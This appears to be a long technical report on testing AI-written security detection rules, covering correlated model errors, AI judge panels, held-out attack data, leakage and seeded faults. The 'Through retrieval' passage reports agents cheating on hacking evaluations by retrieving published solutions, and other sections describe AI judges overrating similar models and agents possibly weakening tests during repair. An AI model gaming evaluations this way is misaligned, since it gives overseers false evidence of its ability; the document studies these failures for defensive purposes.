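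*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, with 224 problems, twelve models and five languages. Groups of three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. The figure fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs in a group, so using different models helped.

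Separating the agent that writes detection rules from the agent that tests them stops the two from copying each other, but both can still make the same mistake independently, such as assuming that `forfiles` accepts only `/c`.

### How alike are different models' mistakes?

Studies of general question answering suggest that such coincidences are common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the public leaderboard Helm. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random errors would have coincided a third of the time. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random errors.

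Models from the same company were somewhat more alike, but so were accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used some models to judge the answers of others. A judge gave too much credit to models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. A model judging detection rules could approve a broken rule for the same reason.

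*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested whether AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Goel and colleagues compared each judge's scores with how far its mistakes overlapped with those of the judged model, more than chance would produce. The correlation averaged 0.84, partly because accurate models both resemble the judges and deserve high scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

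In one example, a large Qwen model acting as judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither included detection rules. But their results give no reason to expect that newer models will be more independent of each other.

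### Nine judges, about two votes

A team might add more reviewers, as Mitiga did. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much extra information such a panel provides. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer.

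Kohli summarised the panel with an effective number of votes, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information:

```
effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors (Kohli writes k and φ̄). Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are unrelated (r = 0), but as only one if they always make the same errors (r = 1). Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes.

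| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.391 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.44 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.46 | 2.18 | 1 |

At a correlation (r) of 0.391, a panel of any size would provide at most about 2.6 independent votes, because the formula approaches 1/r as the number of judges grows. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel. However, a team would need correct answers to find out which judge was best.

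Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli estimates that independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Likewise, when several models approve a detection rule, they may all have missed the same fault.

Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was a Claude model and a Gemini model. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes. By a rougher estimate, panels of human annotators had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models.

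Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators did not choose. But the panel had only 1.99 effective votes on another task, where judges picked the better of two responses and the right choice was fixed in advance. The numbers may differ for detection rules, where a reviewer needs specialised knowledge that only some models have.

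### Choosing a tester

The effective number of votes is a useful measure for a panel of reviewers who all answer the same question. For one author and one tester, the rate at which both make the same mistake is more useful. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate this rate with the same formula that gave the probability of a shared mistake in a rule and its test. The result depends on how often each side is wrong and on the correlation between their mistakes.

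Gorbett and colleagues studied how 15 models judged whether simple claims were true, using small classifiers called probes to read each judgement from the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

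The hypothetical numbers used earlier show why a lower correlation can have so little effect. Suppose that a rule and its test each rest on a false assumption 20% of the time:

| Tester | Test's error rate | Correlation with the author | Rule and test share the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

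Halving the tester's error rate helps about twice as much as changing its model family. The correlation might also rise, since accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. In this example, the more accurate tester is still better unless its correlation with the author exceeds about 0.51.

A team can often make a tester more accurate without changing its model, by supplying real sample events, the log source's documentation and a list of the command's options. A tester with the `forfiles` manual should not miss `-c`, whichever company trained its model. The author should have the manual too, so that both agents are less likely to be wrong.

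## Held-out attack data

Held-out data consists of attack or benign records that the rule's author has never seen and cannot query while writing the rule. Testing on it depends less on what the tester thinks of, which helps because even a tester with the right manual can overlook a procedure.

Several studies have scored model-written rules against hidden rules or hidden attacks, so the evidence for held-out data is more direct than the evidence for separate testers. But none also had an agent write its own tests for the same rules, so they cannot show how many faults such tests would have missed.

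### What to withhold, and from whom

Even if attack events are withheld from the agent, other material can reveal them. An existing rule for the same attack describes the events almost as well as a recording does, and a detailed test report may list the events that a rule missed.

The agent that writes the rules may have search tools, sub-agents that criticise its drafts and a repair loop, and a person may rewrite its instructions after seeing how the last rule performed. If any of these can read the held-out events, information about the events can reach the agent indirectly. Storing the data where the agent has no access is safer than telling the agent not to read it.

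Researchers have hidden a human-written rule from the agent, asked it to write its own, and compared the two. They have also held out attacks, hiding malicious events from the agent and counting how many its rule catches.

An agent that reproduces a hidden rule exactly also reproduces its gaps. If a human rule for `forfiles` lacks `-c`, a perfect copy will miss every attack that uses `-c`. Held-out attacks can reveal the gap, but only if someone has recorded such an attack.

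### Eleven hidden rules at Sublime Security

The email security company Sublime Security has an agent called ADÉ that writes rules for finding malicious emails. Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, compared its rules with those of the company's own experts. For each comparison, they:

1. removed one human-written rule from ADÉ's knowledge base;
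2. gave ADÉ one malicious email that the missing rule would have caught, which an expert had chosen as representative;
3. had ADÉ write a rule from that email;
4. ran both rules on about 45,000 emails that Sublime had received for analysis over 14 days, labelling the relevant ones by hand.

They gave each rule a score:

```
score = ½ × ( TP / (TP + FP)  +  unique TP / (TP + FP) )
```

TP is the number of malicious emails the rule flags, and FP is the number of harmless emails it flags. Unique TP is the number of those malicious emails that no other rule in Sublime's public collection flags. The first term is therefore precision, and the second rewards a rule for catching malicious emails that the other rules miss.

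The table shows seven of the eleven published comparisons:

| Attack | Human rule: TP / FP | Score | ADÉ's rule: TP / FP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callback phishing (a PDF asks the victim to phone a scammer) | 756 / 9 | 0.982 | 31 / 0 | 0.871 |
| Business fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 / 1 | 0.754 | 35 / 0 | 0.557 |
| Fake voicemail notification | 304 / 40 | 0.826 | 6 / 0 | 0.917 |
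| Script hidden in an image file | 276 / 0 | 0.996 | 239 / 0 | 0.998 |
| Fake photo share | 231 / 9 | 0.913 | 202 / 0 | 0.963 |
| Phishing through a Microsoft Dynamics form | 57 / 0 | 0.711 | 56 / 0 | 0.714 |
| Impersonation of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase | 33 / 2 | 0.914 | 116 / 16 | 0.723 |

ADÉ's rules found fewer malicious emails than the human rules in ten of the eleven comparisons. Across all eleven, ADÉ's rules produced 740 true positives and the human rules produced 3,345, counting an email twice if two rules matched it. ADÉ's rules also produced fewer false positives, 16 compared with 66, and all 16 came from the Coinbase rule.

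Bertiger and colleagues do not report how many of the 31 emails were among the 756, or how many callback emails the dataset contained, so the callback result does not show that ADÉ's rule had a recall of 31/756, or 4%. But the human rule clearly covered far more of the attack.

The score does not reflect this kind of difference because it has no term for missed attacks. ADÉ's voicemail rule found 6 malicious emails and the human rule found 304, yet ADÉ's rule scored higher. *More than plausible nonsense* (Filar and Bertiger, 2025) explains that recall often cannot be calculated in live email because nobody knows the total number of attacks. The raw counts still show which of two rules finds more attacks in the same emails.

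In the Coinbase comparison, ADÉ's rule found more than three times as many malicious emails as the human rule, including 75 that no other rule caught, compared with 31 for the human rule. ADÉ's rule scored lower because its precision was 88%, compared with 94% for the human rule, and because other rules already caught 41 of the emails it found.

Bertiger and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The people who wrote the human rules drew on a large collection of emails and wanted to catch a broad behaviour, while ADÉ worked from a single email. The researchers also favoured human rules that were likely to match something in their dataset.

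#### Why the original email was a weak test

ADÉ tests each draft rule on the email it started from. A callback rule that finds 31 emails and one that finds 756 both pass this test, and so would a rule that matches only the original subject line.

A score based on the rules' text did not show the difference either. Bertiger and colleagues calculated this brittleness score to estimate how easily attackers could evade each rule. On a scale of 0 to 100, ADÉ's callback rule scored 69.8 and the human-written one 68.3.

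#### Could ADÉ search the scoring emails?

ADÉ also searches historical email, has sub-agents check the matches for false alerts, and revises the rule. Bertiger and colleagues do not report whether these searches excluded the 45,000 emails used for scoring. According to Sublime Security's current product documentation, *ADÉ*, the agent searches the last 14 days of email by default. The scoring emails also covered 14 days, but that may be a coincidence.

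The study therefore withheld rules but may not have withheld attacks. If ADÉ could search the emails used for scoring, its low false-positive count is less impressive, because it could have revised each rule until the false alerts disappeared. Such access is less likely to explain the low true-positive count, since it should have helped ADÉ find more attacks.

### CTI-REALM: hidden answers, visible attacks

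CTI-REALM, the benchmark that supplied the `at` example, withholds the answers but lets the agent see the attacks. Its full version has 50 tasks: 25 on Linux machines, 17 on Microsoft's Kubernetes service (which runs software in isolated containers) and 8 on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Some tasks involve a single command, while the cloud tasks involve several connected steps.

For each task, Chakraborty and colleagues recorded the patterns that identify an attack event, as well as the relevant attack techniques and log tables. In one set of patterns, the program must be one of three clipboard tools and a command shell must have started it. The scorer counts each row that the agent's query returns as a true positive if the row fits every pattern.

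This is a stronger oracle than the agent's own belief, but it also counts a harmless event as an attack if the event fits the patterns. Chakraborty and colleagues describe computing precision, recall and F1 across the returned rows, so it is unclear how the scorer treats attack events that the query missed.

The quality of the final detection makes up 65% of a task's score. This part of the score combines the query's F1 with a model's rating of the Sigma rule. The remaining 35% is for earlier steps, such as finding the right report and log tables. Chakraborty and colleagues compared the model's ratings of Sigma rules with human ratings on 20 samples and found a correlation of 0.87.

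As in the `at` run, every agent can search existing Sigma rules and query the telemetry that contains the attack before submitting. The main limit is 70 messages per task. The agent in the `at` run found an existing rule for the same technique, but its query still scored poorly.

The table gives the result for each of the ten models at its highest-scoring reasoning setting. The last column is the share of the available detection-quality points, calculated from the published scores.

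| Model | Overall score | Detection quality |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.637 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.624 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.587 | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 0.572 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.572 | 53% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.513 | 41% |
| o3 | 0.471 | 41% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.451 | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.419 | 35% |
| o4-mini | 0.360 | 30% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had a higher overall score than GPT-5, but the whole difference came from the earlier steps. The detection-quality column is a better basis for comparing how well the models write rules. Small differences mean little with only 50 tasks. Of the 120 pairs among the 16 configurations tested, 34 differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

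Scores averaged 0.585 on Linux, 0.517 on Kubernetes and 0.282 on the cloud tasks. Later models did better overall. Chakraborty and colleagues added Claude Mythos Preview, which raised the top score to 0.685. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* reports 72.1% for a system that coordinates several models.

These results show how well agents write a query for an attack they can examine, but probably overstate how well the same query would catch a later attack. To measure performance on later attacks, the benchmark's builders could repeat each emulation with different file names, accounts and procedures, and run the submitted query on the new telemetry.

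### Sigma-Hunter: hidden rules and no attacks

Davaslioglu and Kompella trained Sigma-Hunter, a pair of small models that write Sigma rules, and tested it on held-out rules without attack data. They turned 3,635 public rules into examples of several tasks, such as writing or explaining a rule. Before creating the examples, they assigned each rule to training, validation or testing, so that examples based on one rule could not end up in two groups.

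In the test, models had to write 188 hidden rules. Each prompt contained the rule's title, description, log source, condition structure, field names and some of its values. The models therefore had to complete a partly visible rule, which is easier than writing one from a threat report.

Another model, gpt-oss:20b, compared each answer with the hidden rule and scored it from 0 to 10. The Sigma-Hunter version based on Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged 8.17, compared with 4.61 for Mistral before the extra training. gpt-oss:20b was also one of the models tested, and its own rules averaged 7.88, the highest score among models without the extra training.

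In one example, the hidden rule looked for the download tool `curl.exe` reading a local file through an address that begins with `file:///`. Sigma-Hunter reproduced both conditions and received 10 for overall quality. The rule by gpt-oss:20b checked only for `file:///`, so it could match unrelated programs, and it received 5. The judge identified a real weakness, but without telemetry nobody can tell how many false alerts the omission would cause.

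Sigma-Hunter's score measures how closely a model can follow the way experts write rules, but it is weak evidence of how many attacks the model's rule or the expert's rule would catch.

### Three ways to split the data

One run of an attack can produce dozens of nearly identical records. Dividing the recorded events at random, the simplest way to create held-out data, gives some of these records to the rule author and some to the tester, so the rule author has in effect seen the test. Rule collections have a similar problem. Davaslioglu and Kompella note that close variants of a rule may have remained on both sides of their split.

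Teams can make the two sides differ in a more useful way:

| Split | Author sees | Tester keeps | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| By time | Attacks up to a certain date | Later attacks | The rule depends on tools or addresses that attackers have since replaced |
| By procedure | `at` running a script file | Commands piped to `at` | The rule covers only one procedure |
| By source environment | Logs from one network | Logs from another | The rule depends on local account names, paths or log settings |

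Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, split their data by time. Gemini 3 Pro wrote rules for recognising malware from reports of what a program did in a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspicious files. It based the rules on 4,307 malicious programs from the dataset's first month, September 2019, and the researchers tested the rules on data from the next twelve months.

They kept only rules that raised no false alerts on 7,006 harmless programs from the first month. In later months, the same rules together flagged an average of 1.6% of harmless programs. A perfect result on the data used to select rules can therefore disappear on new data, so a team needs held-out benign events as well as held-out attacks. Later production logs can supply the benign events, much as RuleForge uses production traffic as a gate.

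In *RuleAutoPilot*, Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested rules on recordings other than those used to write them. Their system turns recordings of malware's network traffic into rules for Suricata, a program that inspects such traffic. It first checks each rule on its source recording, where about 81% of the final rules fired.

The researchers then replayed the rules on recordings of other samples. On samples from the same malware family, the generated rules had an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.75 for expert-written rules. On other families, the generated rules scored 0.06 and the expert-written rules 0.16. Low scores are expected there because most of these rules target one family, but they show that passing on the source recording is weak evidence of how a rule will perform on other malware.

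This study used hidden expert rules to label the hidden attacks. Traffic counted as an attack only if one of those rules flagged it, so the expert rules had perfect precision by definition. If a generated rule flagged malicious traffic that the experts had missed, the study counted that as a false alert.

Splitting the data by environment is useful for rules that mention anything local. The `at` rule, for example, excludes an account named `backup`. If a network runs its nightly job under another account name, the exclusion does nothing and analysts receive an alert every night. The exclusion also hides the attack if an intruder has taken over the `backup` account.

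### What 18 out of 20 shows

Suppose a rule catches 18 of 20 held-out executions of an attack, or 90%. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 70% to 97%. If the rule caught 180 of 200, the interval would be 85% to 93%.

The calculation assumes that the 20 executions are independent samples of the attacks the rule will face, which is often untrue. Suppose 18 of the recordings show `at` running a script file and two show a command piped to `at`. The rule from the opening example, which requires `at -f`, catches the 18 and misses the two. Yet its recall over the hypothetical year was 60%, because intruders piped the command in 20 of 50 attacks. That is outside the interval because the recordings do not contain the procedures in the proportions that intruders use.

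If the team counts procedures instead of executions, the rule caught one of two. The interval for that result runs from 9% to 91%, so the result provides almost no information.

The rule might instead catch most variants of both procedures. The uncertainty then depends on how similar the results are within a procedure. The formula that converts nine judges into about two votes also works here:

```
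effective executions = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)
```

Here n is the number of executions, m the number per procedure, and r the correlation between results for the same procedure. For 20 executions, ten of each procedure, and 18 catches, this gives:

| r | Effective executions | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 0.2 | 7.1 | 53% to 99% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 40% to 99% |

A team cannot estimate r reliably from two procedures, so these intervals are illustrations. The team can report both counts, such as "18 of 20 executions, from two procedures". It will usually learn more from recording one execution of a third procedure than from recording ten more of the first.

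Perfect scores on small test sets need the same caution. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a program that looks for unapproved AI agents on company computers. In a test with 12 agents and 9 harmless workloads, the program detected every agent in most runs and raised no false alerts. By the Wilson method, even a perfect run of this size is compatible with a detection rate as low as 76% and a false-alert rate as high as 30%.

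### How held-out data leaks

#### Through training

A language model may have trained on the held-out data before the test. CTI-REALM's telemetry, tasks and answers can be downloaded, so future models may train on them. Sublime's human-written rules are public too. Bertiger and colleagues could remove a rule from ADÉ's knowledge base, but the model that runs ADÉ may still have learned it in training.

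Researchers can check for memorisation by using attacks from after the model's training data ends. Saul and colleagues did so because their main dataset was several years older than Gemini 3. They collected malware from 2026, had a closely related model write rules from 4,307 samples, and tested the rules on another 589. The rules caught 93.9%, compared with 94.2% on the older data, so memorisation probably does not explain the main result.

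Ur Rehman and colleagues also found little sign of memorisation. Their rules had an F1 of 0.533 on recordings from after the model's cutoff and 0.539 on the full set. This comparison understates the difference because 1,116 of the 1,296 recordings were in both groups. The two figures imply an F1 of about 0.58 on the 180 older recordings, which is still only modestly higher than 0.533.

#### Through retrieval

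An agent can also look up the answer during the test. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, found that GPT-5 and o3 had solved some hacking challenges by retrieving published solutions from the internet. In another case, agents found an answer accidentally left in a configuration file. Using attacks from after a model's training cutoff does not prevent this kind of cheating, because the model doesn't need to remember the test from training.

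Existing rules are a less obvious source of information about held-out attacks. ADÉ searches Sublime's collection for rules against similar threats. When Bertiger and colleagues removed the rule for mismatched reply addresses, other rules still caught 764 of that rule's 1,557 malicious emails. Those rules contained information about the same attacks, but ADÉ still wrote a narrow rule in this case.

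#### Through feedback

Held-out data becomes a less independent test as the rule author learns from the results. Meiklejohn's *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* describes this problem in a music-recognition project. Meiklejohn never trained a model on the held-out labels, but used the results to choose features, adjust thresholds and decide when to stop. An agent that reads an evaluation report and proposes the next version of its rules passes information from the held-out data into them in the same way.

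Luck alone can carry a weak rule through a gate if the author has enough attempts. Suppose a rule must catch at least 18 of 20 held-out attacks, and each submitted rule really catches 70% of such attacks:

| Different rules submitted | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 20 | 51% |

The table assumes that the rules' results are independent. Small revisions of one rule tend to pass or fail together, so they are less likely to produce a lucky pass. But an author that learns which attacks its rule missed can pass without luck by adding a condition for each one.

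*Detecting Shadow AI* gives an example of test data losing its independence through reuse. The detector's developers had used some of the test episodes to correct errors that those episodes exposed in an earlier version. The paper gives this as one reason the perfect score overstates the detector's performance.

ADÉ's customers face a similar problem. The agent refines a rule on historical email, then calculates the rule's precision from its final search of the same email. Automatic activation is off by default, but customers can turn it on for rules above a chosen precision, which is preset to 99%. A rule that matches six malicious emails and nothing else scores 100%, although a rule with a true precision of about 61% could produce the same result. Sublime Security warns that a small number of matches can inflate the figure.

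### Keeping the data useful

A team can keep two sets of attacks. The agent develops the rule on the first set, where it may see every event and every failure. The team hides the second set from the agent and uses it only when the agent considers the rule finished. The agent can then get detailed feedback without seeing the attacks used to decide whether the rule passes.

The final set needs the same limits as the information barrier, with one verdict for the whole set and few attempts. A single verdict has two possible values, while separate results for 20 attacks have more than a million possible combinations. The limit on attempts should apply to the attack rather than the session, or the agent could get more attempts by starting a new conversation. A person can still investigate a failure, but once they explain it to the author, the attacks involved belong in the development set.

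The team should also remove existing rules and reports about the held-out attacks from the agent's search tools, and block internet access during the test. CAISI recommends reviewing transcripts of agents' work for signs of cheating. For a detection agent, these could include queries to forbidden tables or searches for the dataset's name.

A tester can replace attacks that the rule author has learned about with fresh recordings. For example, the tester could run the `at` command on a clean machine with new file names, accounts and times, using both procedures. This takes minutes for a simple command but much longer for an attack on a cloud service. The old recordings are still useful as regression tests.

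### Are held-out attacks only past attacks?

The main objection to held-out data is that it contains only attacks that someone has already carried out and recorded. A rule may catch all of them and still miss a later attack that uses a new procedure.

An attack only has to be new to a rule's author to test whether the rule works beyond the attacks it was based on. A split by time uses past attacks in place of future ones. The 2020 malware, for example, was new relative to the 2019 samples from which Saul and colleagues generated their rules.

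The version that let the model decide uncertain cases missed between 3% and 7% of malware each month from families in the first month's data, and between 5% and 26% from families that appeared later. The miss rate was higher for the new families in 11 of the 12 months. The rules still caught most of the malware from new families because different families often behave similarly when they run.

These figures are probably optimistic for a rule in use, because the malware makers of 2020 were not trying to evade it. Ur Rehman and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who study their system's behaviour and adapt. A team can partly fill this gap by asking a tester to read the finished rule and try to evade it on a real machine. Reading the rule makes it easier to find an attack it misses, and the machine's log shows whether the attempt succeeded.

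## Seeded faults and human spot checks

A team normally doesn't know how many faulty rules its tests and reviewers have missed. It can measure how well these checks work by adding deliberate defects, called seeded faults, to some rules and counting how many the checks catch.

### Altering a rule to test its tests

Software developers call the basic method mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. If all the tests pass on a copy, they have missed its change. The mutation score is the share of altered copies that the tests reject, leaving out copies that behave the same as the original program. The security company Trail of Bits recommends the method in *Use mutation testing to find the bugs your tests don't catch* (2025) because coverage figures alone are a poor guide to test quality.

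The method also works on rules. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) applied eight kinds of change, such as swapping a logical operator or altering a date, at every possible place in 113 medical rules. This produced 2,279 altered rules.

The broken `forfiles` rule requires `Image` to equal `forfiles.exe` and `CommandLine` to contain `/c`. Suppose the agent that wrote it also wrote three test events:

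| Image | CommandLine | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| `forfiles.exe` | `forfiles /p c:\windows\system32 /m notepad.exe /c calc.exe` | Alert |
| `cmd.exe` | `cmd /c dir` | No alert |
| `forfiles.exe` | `forfiles /p c:\logs /m *.log` | No alert |

The next table shows how these tests respond to seven altered versions of the rule:

| Change to the rule | Effect on the test events | Tests |
|---|---|---|
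| Drop the condition on `Image` | `cmd /c dir` raises an alert | Reject |
| Drop the condition on `CommandLine` | The harmless `forfiles` command raises an alert | Reject |
| Replace AND with OR | Both harmless events raise alerts | Reject |
| Read `ParentImage` instead of `Image` | The attack raises no alert | Reject |
| Loosen `/c` to `/` | The harmless `forfiles` command raises an alert | Reject |
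| `Image` ends with `\forfiles.exe` | The attack raises no alert | Reject |
| `Image` ends with `forfiles.exe` | None | Accept |

The tests reject six of the seven versions, a mutation score of 86%. An author can use such a score to improve the tests. If the tests included only the attack and `cmd /c dir`, they would meet the minimum standard in *Applying software engineering discipline to threat detection* (2026) but reject only four versions. The author could see from the two extra survivors that nothing tests the `/c` condition.

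Only the last two versions in the table would work properly on a real machine, where `Image` holds the full path. The others either never fire or raise an alert for any program that uses `/c`. The original rule is broken but passes every test, while the tests reject one of the two working versions, and that rejection counts as a success in the mutation score.

A circular test can score well on a rule that has never worked, because mutation testing treats the original program's output as correct. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) counts an altered program as rejected when its output differs from the original's. According to *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021), the method makes only simple changes because it assumes that the program is already close to correct.

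Even for ordinary code, the mutation score is only a moderate guide to how well tests detect real bugs. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) compared the mutation scores of AI-written tests with the share of real bugs they detected. The correlations were between 0.48 and 0.51 with one way of combining the results, and weaker with another.

### Changing the rule and the test together

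To find out whether its checks catch shared mistakes, a team has to seed false assumptions about the world. It can start with a rule and a test that both agree with a real log record, choose a false assumption, and change both to fit it:

| False assumption | Change to the rule | Change to the tests | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Image` holds a bare name | Require `forfiles.exe` exactly | Put the bare name in the event | One real log record |
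| The option is always `/c` | Remove `-c` | Remove the event with `-c` | The command's manual |
| The attackers always start PowerShell | Require `powershell` in the command line | Make the event start PowerShell | The threat report |
| Nobody uses `forfiles` for housekeeping | Remove the exclusions | Remove the clean-up events | Production logs |

The altered rules all pass their altered tests. The exercise therefore measures the checks that come after the agent's own tests, such as a run on historical data, a judge model or a human reviewer.

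The team needs an answer key to keep the seeded rules out of production, and reviewers should not be able to tell seeded rules from ordinary ones. The team should also include some correct rules to identify reviewers who reject almost everything, as Mitiga's first red-team agent did. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted about 1% of buggy programs but rejected 14% to 16% of correct ones when asked to explain their verdicts.

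The choice of faults also matters, because a team that seeds only textbook faults will overrate its checks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five Python functions, then repeated this with different bugs. AI reviewers did well on textbook bugs, such as a page count that is off by one, but detection ranged from 0% to 100% for bugs that required knowledge of a particular field. In a detection rule, a missing bracket is a textbook fault, but a reviewer must know the log source to recognise the bare name in `Image` as a fault.

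### Restoring real bugs

Faults that a team invents may differ from those that agents produce. *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing*, an evaluation published in August 2026, used real bugs instead. A software team found bugs that it had already fixed in its own product, undid one fix at a time, and ran the same AI-written tests on the good and bad versions:

| Good version | Bad version | Meaning |
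|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | The test detects the bug |
| Pass | Pass | The test misses the bug, or checks something the bug does not affect |
| Fail | Pass | The test may treat the broken behaviour as correct |
| Fail | Fail | The test is broken, or both versions share another bug |

The team reviewed more than 200 fixed bugs but found only two that gave a clear contrast between the versions. About half of the bugs it tried to restore made no difference to behaviour.

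A mid-tier model then wrote tests for the two affected features. It received either detailed test specifications or one-line criteria, with or without access to the source code. One bug broke two required behaviours and the other broke one:

| What the model received | Hard bug | Easy bug | Other real bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and specifications | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 |
| Source code and one-line criteria | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 |
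| Specifications only | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| One-line criteria only | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 |

The tests' appearance did not show which were better. For the hard bug, the model wrote one suite of 20 scripts and another of five. Both looked professional and passed on the good version, but only one detected the bug.

The detailed specifications did not help because one of them required the tests to check an output that the bug did not change. Four separate sessions followed that instruction and missed the bug, much as several testers who rely on the same threat report can all miss what it leaves out.

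Only a model that could read the source code wrote tests that caught the hard bug, whereas Konstantinou and colleagues found that hiding faulty code helped. The model probably learned from the code how to create the unusual internal state in which the bug appeared. It was also instructed to judge correctness by the written requirement, not by the code. With two features and one run per condition, the evaluation is too small to show whether testers should generally see the code.

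The team also checked whether agents weakened tests while repairing them. After each repair, it reran the test on the bad version to see whether the test still detected the bug. It found no weakened tests, but the agents had instructions to leave a test failing and report the disagreement if the product was wrong.

Detection teams could do the same with rules they have repaired, since the version history holds both a bad version and a good one. The comparison would also expose faulty tests, such as the old `forfiles` event with the bare name. Public collections could supply more examples. *You Cannot Escape Me* (2023) found that 12 of 292 Sigma rules failed to detect what their authors intended, and the maintainers corrected four after the researchers supplied fixes.

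This comparison is easiest to run during a repair, when both versions of the rule are available. The new test should fail on the old rule for the expected reason. A failure caused by a missing field in the event would not show that the test detects the fault.

### A spot check that leaves the tests until last

Some false assumptions will get past every automatic check, so a person who knows the network should examine a sample of finished rules. For the `forfiles` rule, the reviewer could work in this order:

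1. Read the source report and write down the behaviour to detect. Here, an intruder uses `forfiles` to start another program.
2. Look at one real log record from the same source. If there is none, run `forfiles` on a test machine. The record shows a full path in `Image`.
3. Read the rule and compare it with the record. The bare name cannot match, so the original rule fails here.
4. List other procedures from the manual and past attacks, such as using `-c`, and check whether the rule covers each one.
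5. List harmless look-alikes, such as log clean-ups, and search production logs to see how common they are.
6. Record a verdict and the reasons for it.
7. Open the agent's tests. Note which procedures and look-alikes have no test, and where each expected result came from.

The reviewer may change the verdict after the last step, but the first verdict stays on record.

The search for look-alikes has to cover the right population. *The Real Reason You Won't Hand the Work to AI*, by the security company Huntress, describes an attacker who took over a Microsoft 365 account without triggering any rule. A model examined the attacker's activity and proposed a rule based on an application identifier that was rare in the victim's organisation. The identifier belonged to the Outlook desktop program, which appears in legitimate activity at more than 17% of Huntress's customers.

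The model had measured the identifier correctly, but only in one organisation. Tests based on that organisation's logs would probably have passed, because the attack event contained the identifier and most harmless events there did not.

When Huntress ran the same query across all its customers, the mistake was obvious. The wider search also found a malicious identifier that appeared in only three organisations and was used only to rewrite inbox rules. A detection rule now uses that identifier and has so far produced two true positives and no false positives.

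### Why the order matters

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. People may follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. A reviewer who sees that the tests passed is prone to the second mistake.

No published study appears to have measured how many faults people catch in agent-written detection rules. The closest evidence comes from code review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs that contained seeded faults. Developers found a median of 50% of the faults both when they worked alone and when they started with a GPT-4 review that already identified 42% of the faults on average. When they had the GPT-4 review, they concentrated on the lines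 it mentioned and found few additional faults. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the developer has submitted comments.

Tests can attract attention in the same way. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) cites an earlier eye-tracking study in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. The paper's own experiment included no tests. Its 32 practitioners spent up to 60% longer looking at code labelled as AI-written, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly.

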